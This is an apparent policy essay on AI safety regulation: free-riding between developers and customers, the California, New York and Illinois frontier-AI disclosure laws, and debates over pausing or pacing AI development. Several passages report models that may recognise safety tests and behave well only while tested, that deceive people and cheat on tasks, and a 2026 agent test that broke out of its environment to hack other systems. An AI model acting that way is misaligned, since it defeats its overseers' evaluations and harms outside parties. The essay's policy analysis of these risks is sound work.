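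The topping-up matters too, but it wouldn't prevent backfiring in every case. Sometimes the developer alone makes the product much safer than its customers would have chosen. If the developer's share of revenue were fixed, a minimum standard between those two levels could still tempt it to stop and leave the work to its customers.

Whether a weak downstream rule is dangerous depends partly on contracts. A large bank that negotiates its own terms can demand a discount if it has to repair the model's faults. A small company that pays the list price can't, though it may be able to switch to a safer model. Laufer and colleagues accept that healthy competition between developers could reduce the danger. Tsoy's more reassuring analysis covers minor, frequent errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

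### What the simple game leaves out

In both models, the developer's safety work and the downstream company's are at least partly interchangeable. That assumption is reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, which either company can filter out, but much less so for the largest risks. A company that makes software for doctors can't easily tell whether the underlying model has hidden aims, and its filters can't stop someone from using the same model elsewhere to learn about pathogens.

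If the developer's own work is what prevents a catastrophe, a much wider range of rules could do harm. A floor of 0.60 on the product alone counts as a success in the table because it raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.60, but the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.05. In the example, every floor on the product between 0.375 and about 0.93 reduces the developer's contribution. Most of these floors still make the product safer on paper, so a regulator who looked only at finished products would usually see an improvement.

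Some dangers arise before a model reaches any downstream company. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not yet been released, so a rule for finished products wouldn't have applied. The game leaves out such accidents because safety matters in it only once there is something to sell.

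The game also has one developer and, in its main results, one customer. If the developer instead supplies both a hospital product and a legal product, with the same costs and an equal split of revenue on each, its safety work earns it money from both. Without rules, it adds 0.50 and both products reach a safety level of 0.75. If a regulator then requires at least 0.65 for the hospital product alone, the developer does slightly better by cutting its contribution to 0.25. The hospital product falls to 0.65, and the legal product, whose maker has no duty to make up the difference, falls to 0.50.

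This outcome is worse than the one in the original game, but it becomes less serious as the developer gains customers. With nine unregulated products instead of one, a rule for the hospital product could reduce the safety of the others by only about 9%. A frontier developer with thousands of customers probably has little reason to redesign its safety work around a rule for one industry. A rule that covered most of its customers would be more worrying.

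The game also depends on the assumption that customers pay for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford promoted safety in 1956, offering seat belts for an extra $9, and gained no advantage over its competitors. If AI customers are like Ford's, developers have little commercial reason to invest in safety, and a weak rule would displace little voluntary effort. Developers may also invest because they fear lawsuits or because their staff care about the risks. They would then have less reason to stop when a customer takes on a legal duty. The game therefore applies best to safety work that companies do because customers will pay for it.

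Perfect enforcement is another strong assumption. Relaxing it has mixed effects, and enforcement that is good but not perfect may be the most dangerous kind. If the floor is again 0.45 and the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its customer will ignore the rule and add only 0.25, the developer adds 0.05 instead of nothing. The product still reaches 0.45 if the customer complies, but only 0.30 if it doesn't, far below the 0.50 it would have reached without the rule. If the developer thought the customer was very likely to cheat, it would invest as much as it would without the rule.

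The game also ends after a single product, so it can't address whether weak laws lead to stronger ones.

### Laws that resemble the bad case

A law would fit the game's bad case if it set a minimum standard for downstream companies, imposed nothing on developers, and required slightly less than the industry was already doing. Major AI laws that do all three are hard to find. Laufer and colleagues mention Colorado's AI Act, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 (which never became law) only as examples of rules that distinguish between developers and the companies that use their models. Laufer has written that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

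State laws on frontier models mostly regulate developers, not their customers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is about the implementation of California's act, one of these laws. The laws may have other faults, but they don't give developers a reason to leave safety to their customers.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and downstream companies, which is broadly what Laufer and colleagues' results favour. But only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, while developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and follow copyright rules. From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software built on one of these less powerful models will have to meet detailed safety requirements that the model's developer doesn't face. This part of the Act looks most like the case in which a weak rule backfires.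 Whether it would backfire depends on whether the requirements are weaker than what such companies would have done anyway, and critics of the Act usually complain that the requirements are too strict.

Rules for particular uses are a closer match to the game. New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain tools, but it puts no equivalent duty on the software's developer. The law sets no minimum score, so it has no direct counterpart to the game's floor, and an employer can comply even with a poor result. The state laws that Curl and Rozenshtein counted cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, and the total doesn't show how many put duties only on downstream companies.

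There is no field evidence that an AI rule has backfired in this way. Laufer and colleagues used no data on real companies, and they say there were few examples to observe. They offer comparisons from other industries instead. In the 1990s, American courts held the internet company Prodigy responsible for a user's post because it moderated its service, but cleared CompuServe because it didn't. Congress passed Section 230, which protects internet companies from such liability, partly because it feared that they would stop moderating. The case shows that legal duties can discourage effort, but for a different reason than in the game. The courts penalised Prodigy for moderating, whereas the developer in the game cuts its effort because somebody else must make up for it.

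Amazon's delivery contractors are a better comparison. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving the contractors and the pressure that Amazon's policies put on them, while Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. This resembles a large company leaving safety to smaller ones that have the legal duty. But the investigations don't show how many people would have died if the contractors had had no legal duty either. For AI, a good test would measure how much safety work developers did before and after a downstream rule took effect, and compare it with their safety work on models sold mainly to customers the rule didn't cover.

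## Can disclosure and testing rules create false confidence?

The main American laws on frontier models apply to developers, so they avoid the free-riding problem. They mostly require companies to disclose information, by publishing their safety plans, summarising their risk assessments and reporting serious accidents. These rules don't stop anyone from releasing a model. They could make people less safe if the information reassures people more than it should, or if companies avoid learning things they would have to disclose.

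### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

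Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they identify dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

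New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions and size thresholds as Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315). New York's law was tougher before the amendment, which cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
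|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the company "handles" each subject | How the company "approaches" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
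| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Vague promises

A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Outsiders can catch it breaking a promise to hold back any model that scores above a stated level on a test, but they can hardly catch it breaking a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". MichaelDickens predicts that a duty to publish and follow a framework may lead companies to write toothless ones. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect this, which is that ambiguity leaves managers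 free to respond to competitors and gives them leverage in negotiations with regulators. But the paper also finds that the leading companies' frameworks contain firm commitments to withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing, so the frameworks are not uniformly vague.

The best-documented dispute so far is about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if such a model could also work independently over long periods, though it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

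This is an alleged breach, and only California's attorney general can take it to court. The dispute shows how ambiguous wording weakens the law. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, and the ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the wording to escape SB 53. Testing whether the law makes frameworks vaguer would require comparing their commitments before and after it took effect, ideally alongside those of developers the law doesn't cover.

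Companies can also change their promises. SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to a framework to publish the change and their reasons, so a company could apparently loosen a commitment, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

Vague frameworks alone would make the law useless but not harmful. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the state might only have made an existing practice compulsory. The law would do harm if companies made weaker promises than before, or if the public took its existence as evidence of safety. Critics call the second problem safety-washing, which means presenting work or rules as improving safety when they do little for it.

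*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that another part of SB 53, its whistleblower provisions, creates false confidence. Late amendments limited the new protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a danger wouldn't qualify. Other employees keep California's general whistleblower protections, but one who had read only the headlines might speak up believing that the stronger protections applied.

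### Reasons not to look

A company can report only what it knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has some dangerous ability, and a test to find out costs $1 million. If the model has the ability, fixing the problem would cost $30 million, while leaving it alone would cost the company $50 million on average, from the chance of an accident. The expected cost is $4 million with the test ($1 million plus a tenth of $30 million) and $5 million without it (a tenth of $50 million), so the company runs the test.

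If the company must also report whatever the test finds, and the resulting investigations and lost customers would cost another $15 million, the expected cost of testing rises to $5.5 million. The company is then better off not testing. The fine for failing to report makes no difference, because a company that hasn't tested has nothing to report.

The state laws are less exposed to this problem than a bare reporting duty would be. A company that has promised certain tests in its framework would break the law by skipping them, so it can avoid looking for problems mainly by leaving tests out when it writes the framework. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period also starts once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes obvious signs harder to ignore. Under all three laws, a model deceiving its developer can be a reportable incident, but not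 if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Developers can therefore test for deception without triggering an incident report, although officials may then learn of it only in a summary.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that labeling a model cautiously can expose a company to accusations. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" cybersecurity threshold, but applied the label because it couldn't rule this out. The Midas Project based its accusation on that label. Another company might conclude that it is safer to wait for proof before applying one.

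This is still a prediction, since there is no documented case of a developer dropping a test because of SB 53. Such a case would be hard to find, because a test that nobody ran leaves few traces. The landowners who cut their pines before woodpeckers arrived show that this kind of incentive can change what people do, but they faced a much larger loss than the burden of extra paperwork.

### Thresholds in the wrong place

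A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then in two years developers could match a model that takes $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations today using a quarter of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

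The revenue threshold misses companies that have plenty of investment but little revenue. It also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

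Companies could also deliberately stay below a threshold. This seems unlikely for a revenue threshold, since few companies would give up sales to avoid some paperwork and a possible $1 million fine. Splitting up a company to get under the threshold is also hard, because affiliates' revenue is counted together. It is easier to stop a training run just short of $10^{26}$ operations. An unusual cluster of models slightly below that figure would be good evidence of gaming, but developers often keep their training compute secret.

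The threshold for reportable incidents is the one that has visibly failed. According to a letter from state attorneys general (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment, without the filters it uses in public products. The experiment led to the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack, which the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake.

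The definitions explain how that could happen. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can fall outside all four. New York and Illinois copied these definitions. Legislators defined incidents narrowly so that companies wouldn't have to report trivial faults, but officials also need to hear about near misses, because those are the only accidents they can learn from before a catastrophe.

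### What a passed test proves

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. If they fail, either the model lacks the ability or they didn't find the right way to bring it out. Tests for misalignment have a further problem, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently.

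Buyers could underestimate the risk if dangerous models can detect a safety test. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models are dangerous and a test catches 16 of them. If developers hold those 16 back, they release 84 models, 4 of them dangerous. But if half of the 16 detect the test and pass it, developers release 92 models, 12 of them dangerous. Buyers who trust the original figures would expect one in 21 released models to be dangerous, but the actual figure would be about one in eight.

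Even the weaker test prevents harm as long as people behave as they would have without it. It backfires if people use AI for much riskier work because a model passed. With the better test, 4 dangerous models remain instead of 20, so people's exposure would have to grow more than fivefold to outweigh the benefit. With the weaker one, an increase of just over two-thirds would be enough. Researchers have observed models considering that they might be in a test, but the claim that buyers or officials will take greater risks because a model passed is still a prediction.

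Testing can also cause harm directly. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a test. Nothing suggests that a law required that test, but rules that call for more testing of dangerous abilities should also require secure places to do it.

### What officials can do with the information

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. They warn that proposals often don't match the harm they are meant to address, and that governments may lack the capacity to carry them out.

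Some state laws contain rules that could create false confidence. New York's registration form covers a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. Staff there can file a report on a deceptive model, but they need expertise to judge whether the report is alarming. The value of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies, and AI has few agreed standards.

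Supporters of disclosure reply that governments have to start somewhere. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. MichaelDickens, who wants much stricter rules, still supports such laws, partly because published tests and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that people will learn about frightening behaviour while there is time to act.

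The events of 2026 partly support this. After the summer's incidents, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company now wanted the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that strengthening it might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

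So governments do seem to respond to warning signs. But SB 53 did little to reveal this one, because the law didn't cover the incident and the attorneys general based their account on public reporting.

The same events are evidence against the worry that weak laws make politicians complacent. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called the incidents a "warning shot" and urged AI companies to agree on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify. They were the lead sponsors of all three laws and had the most reason to believe those laws were enough. Without the summer's frightening incidents, legislators might have been more easily satisfied. MichaelDickens looked for evidence that small measures lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous study in that search was a 1983 review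 of experiments on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to accept a bigger one, and its results were mixed.

### Possible repairs

A safe harbour would promise leniency to companies that promptly report a problem, which would reduce the cost of finding one. In the invented example, the developer would test again if reporting cost it less than $10 million, rather than the $15 million it costs now. American aviation has a safe harbour for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a programme run by NASA. The state laws help by keeping incident reports out of public records, but they don't promise leniency. Companies could use reports to escape penalties for recklessness, so a safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations and failures to fix a known problem.

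Experts widely support having independent auditors check what companies say about themselves. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent" industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require any. Illinois's audits start in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the public gets a version with sensitive parts removed.

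These conditions address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still want next year's contract. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them. A bigger limitation is that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A company with a vague framework could therefore get a clean report. This could create false confidence, because the public might take the independent auditor's approval as a judgement that the models are safe.

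Mengesha proposes to reduce vagueness by having companies file plans with a public registry, saying what they would do in specified emergencies, in a standard format for easy comparison. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the triggers in their plans were met. A company with a vague plan would risk less, so Mengesha would also tie benefits, such as access to public computing resources, to the quality of the plans.

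Updating the thresholds is easier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the legislature must make any change. New York's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements itself, and from 2028 it will recommend amendments in an annual report. New York's review is broad enough to include incident definitions, where the gap has already appeared, but neither state's review is specifically about them.

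An expiry date would go further by ending a rule unless legislators renewed it. Neither California's law nor New York's has one. Expiry would have limited the damage from a rule like the one behind export-grade encryption, but only if programmers had also removed the weak code. It would also let opponents end a useful law just by blocking its renewal. A legislature could avoid this by letting only the numerical thresholds expire and keeping the duties. For example, the $10^{26}$ threshold might expire after three years. An agency would have to set a new one before then, and the old figure would stay in force if the agency missed the deadline.

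## Would slowing or pausing AI development lower the danger or raise it?

Disclosure laws don't limit what developers can train. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow the whole field, and in September the heads of the largest companies agreed that development should slow. Opponents think a slowdown would make AI more dangerous. The effect of a pause depends heavily on who stops and who continues, though the two sides often argue about it as if it were a single policy.

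A company can pause AI development without anyone's permission, but its competitors will carry on. A government can stop every company in its own country but not those abroad. An international pause would also cover rival states, which distrust each other, so it would need a way to verify compliance. Governments could also hold off on a pause for now and prepare the means to impose one later, for example by learning to inspect large data centres.

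### The case for restraint

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) sets out the basic argument for slowing down. Safety work takes time, even if AI does much of it, and at each stage developers need enough time to make sure that the next, more capable systems won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits developers might realistically run out of time, yet rejects restraint even then, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

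Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks an ideally coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by several years while it worked on safety. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint in the real world are that enforcing it could concentrate power and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" now, so that governments can slow development if the evidence becomes more worrying.

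### The jump when a pause ends

One common objection is that a pause creates an overhang. During the pause, chips keep getting better and training methods keep getting more efficient, but nobody is allowed to use these improvements to build a stronger model. When the pause ends, companies can use them all at once.

Suppose that each year chips deliver $c$ times as much computing per dollar, and that better algorithms let the same computing do the work of $a$ times as much. After a pause of $t$ years, the effective computing power that a fixed budget can buy has grown by a factor of

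$$J = (c \times a)^t.$$

For chips, we assume $c = 1.3$. For algorithms, Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That gives three halvings in two years, so algorithms alone contribute a factor of 8.

| During a two-year pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
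| Both improve at the usual rate | 1.7 | 8 | 13.5 |
| Algorithms improve at half speed | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Algorithm research stops | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

If companies also doubled their stock of chips during the pause, every figure in the last column would double. The 95% confidence interval for the algorithms estimate runs from five to 14 months per halving, which puts the first row's jump between about 5.5 and 47.

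Most of the jump comes from algorithms, which are also the hardest thing for a government to freeze. But researchers need a lot of compute to test new algorithms, and Carlsmith therefore expects progress to slow if a pause restricts compute. So the middle row is probably more realistic than the first.

Even in the first row, the jump only takes developers to where they would have been without a pause. The danger is how quickly they get there. Normally their effective compute would grow about 3.7-fold in a year, but it could grow 50-fold in the first year after the pause. Researchers would have no chance to study the models in between, and everyone else would have less time to adapt. The pause backfires if this sudden change does more harm than two extra years of safety work prevents.

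Lifting the pause gradually would help. If regulators let effective compute grow sixfold each year, developers would need just over five years to return to their old path. But the government would have to keep enforcing a limit long after announcing the end of the pause, and it might stop early if a rival country were catching up.

The historical evidence for overhang is thin. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external halted a technology, its main inputs kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. The first jet-powered car broke the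 record in 1963, and speeds then rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

Governments and wars seldom halt a technology while its inputs keep improving, so the search may have included few cases that could have produced overhang. AI Impacts also suggests that overhang is rare because bans drive investors and talented people out of a field and reduce demand for its inputs. Both reasons would apply less strongly to an AI pause that restricted only the training of new models, because companies would still buy chips to run existing ones. A pause could plausibly cause overhang, but there is little basis for treating that as the likely result.

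### Safety research during a pause

A pause might also fail to produce the safety research that justifies it. Some critics argued in 2023 that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, learn mainly by testing ideas on the latest models. Before large language models, the field had little to experiment on and made little practical progress. A pause at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, might have put researchers in a similar position.

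In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, largely accepts this argument for 2023 but rejects it for 2026. Amodei compares studying alignment in the early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people, cheat on tasks and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have real misbehaviour to study. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

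That is a judgement about how fast research would go, which nobody has measured. The first months of a pause would probably be the most valuable, because researchers have a backlog of problems they can already observe. After several years, the remaining problems might well be ones that appear only in stronger models, and the 2023 objection would then apply again.

Carlsmith thinks a pause should leave room for alignment research, including research done by AI systems, which would need compute and access to capable models. But alignment research often makes models more useful too. Training on human feedback, for instance, made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers and much better at following instructions. An exemption for safety research would therefore be hard to police, while a strict ban would stop some of the work the pause is supposed to make time for.

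### Less careful rivals

A company that stops alone gains little time. If it is ahead, it can slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". After that, it has to speed up again or fall behind. OpenAI says it recently paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

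Companies that stay in the race say they can improve it from within. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because job candidates and customers value them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI faster, and that its safety practices are still badly inadequate. Whether a company reduces the danger by dropping out depends on whether it improves safety across the field more than it speeds up development, and neither writer measures these effects.

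National pauses raise the same problem on a bigger scale. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, above all China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Other critics expect a national pause to send developers and investment to countries with looser rules.

Some numbers show when this would make a pause backfire. To illustrate a race between two countries, Carlsmith supposes that there is a 50% chance of extinction if your own country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if the rival does. Suppose also that your country would certainly be first without a pause, and that a national pause would cut its 50% to 30% by giving researchers more time. If $q$ is the chance that the pause lets the rival win, it raises the risk of extinction when

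$$0.3(1-q) + 0.6q > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the rival were as careful as your own country, so that both carried a 50% risk, the pause couldn't raise the risk of extinction, however likely the rival was to win. Displacement raises the risk only if the replacement is more dangerous, as the coal plants that replaced Germany's reactors were. Some people would still oppose the pause because they fear living under the rival's rule even if nobody dies.

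Carlsmith argues that rival countries may not be bound to race on AI, because a country that rushes ahead while its rival waits creates a risk of extinction that nobody currently faces. People often assume instead that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

In this example, extinction has a value of 0, a world led by your own country 1, and a world led by the rival 0.2. Carlsmith supposes that if both countries wait, the eventual risk of extinction is only 10% and the surviving world falls between those led by either country, say at 0.6. If both rush, each is assumed to be equally likely to win. Your country's expected values are then as follows.

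| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Your country does best by copying its rival. If both countries see the situation this way, waiting and racing are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. A country that assumes its rival will race therefore has a good reason to race too.

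The result depends on how much each country fears the other. If the middle world's value is always halfway between the other two, a country will wait alongside its rival only if it values a rival-led world at more than about 0.11. Below that, rushing is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Carlsmith adds that leaders who don't believe in the risk of extinction may rush anyway, and might refuse even an agreement under which everybody slows down.

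### The cost of waiting

A delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI could do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only people alive today. Everyone runs some risk of dying each year, and safe superintelligence might greatly reduce that risk. Waiting is therefore justified only while each extra year lowers the danger from AI by more than this yearly risk. On this view, a pause of a few years might be justified, but one of a decade or more generally isn't.

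Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war. If superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

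Suppose that the risk from misaligned AI starts at 10% and safety research halves it every year. The first four years of delay would then remove 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.63 percentage points. Somebody who cares only about people alive today should want the pause to end after three years, because the fourth year's reduction is below their threshold of 0.75 points. If they cared only about humanity's survival, their threshold would be 0.1 points, and they should want the pause to last six years. Two people with these different priorities could therefore disagree about when to resume development even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

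Waiting becomes riskier if AI already available during the pause makes it easier to engineer a pandemic, since that raises the background risk, and less risky if the same AI helps doctors save lives. The calculation also does not justify delay when safety research is making no progress, even if the danger is very high. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, since the remaining risk may be smaller than the risk of continuing to wait.

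### A pause that never ends

Some opponents worry that governments would never lift a pause. After Fukushima, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, which turned into a permanent phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests later became a treaty. An AI pause could also last, especially if ending it required developers to prove that a model had no hidden aims, which nobody knows how to do.

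Other moratoriums have ended. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. According to AI Impacts, a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which regulators later relaxed. The scientists had the manageable task of sorting experiments by risk and agreeing on precautions for each. A pause that begins with a similarly limited task is more likely to end than one that waits for a general assurance of safety.

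An indefinite pause would also be hard to enforce. Carlsmith thinks compute limits could hold for a few years but doubts they could last for decades as algorithms improve and illicit projects need fewer chips. Stopping the research itself would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening because of the power it would give whoever ran it.

The objections to a pause partly conflict with each other. A permanent pause would produce no sudden jump, but a pause that governments can't enforce won't be permanent. If they can enforce it everywhere, it won't drive development to rivals. It would therefore be a mistake to add up the full harm of all these outcomes, though an opponent can still argue that each has some chance of happening and that together they outweigh the benefit.

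### The calls for pacing in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it didn't ask for a pause. Its 1,171 signatories reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

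Preparing the means to pause later avoids most of the objections to pausing now, because nothing stops yet. It could still do harm, because companies that expect a cap on training next year have a reason to finish their biggest training runs this year, much as forest owners in North Carolina cut their pines before woodpeckers arrived. A cap that froze each company at its current level would strengthen this incentive. So far this is only a prediction. Having no tools ready is also risky, since a government frightened by an accident might have to choose between doing nothing and improvising a ban.

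On 12 September, Amodei published the first of the two essays on pacing. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei's plan has three steps.

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its commitments.
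2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Descriptions of the September announcements as a promised pause are wrong. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down, and the other three leaders endorsed the general direction in short posts. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting training. In November, the second essay called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

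Critics doubted the companies' motives. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the terms, though it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

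Competition law was also an obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

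OpenAI went further in November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) and other outlets, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross shared capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached specific milestones. *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, noted that the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be or when it might take effect. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that limits should depend on how far AI surpasses people and could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

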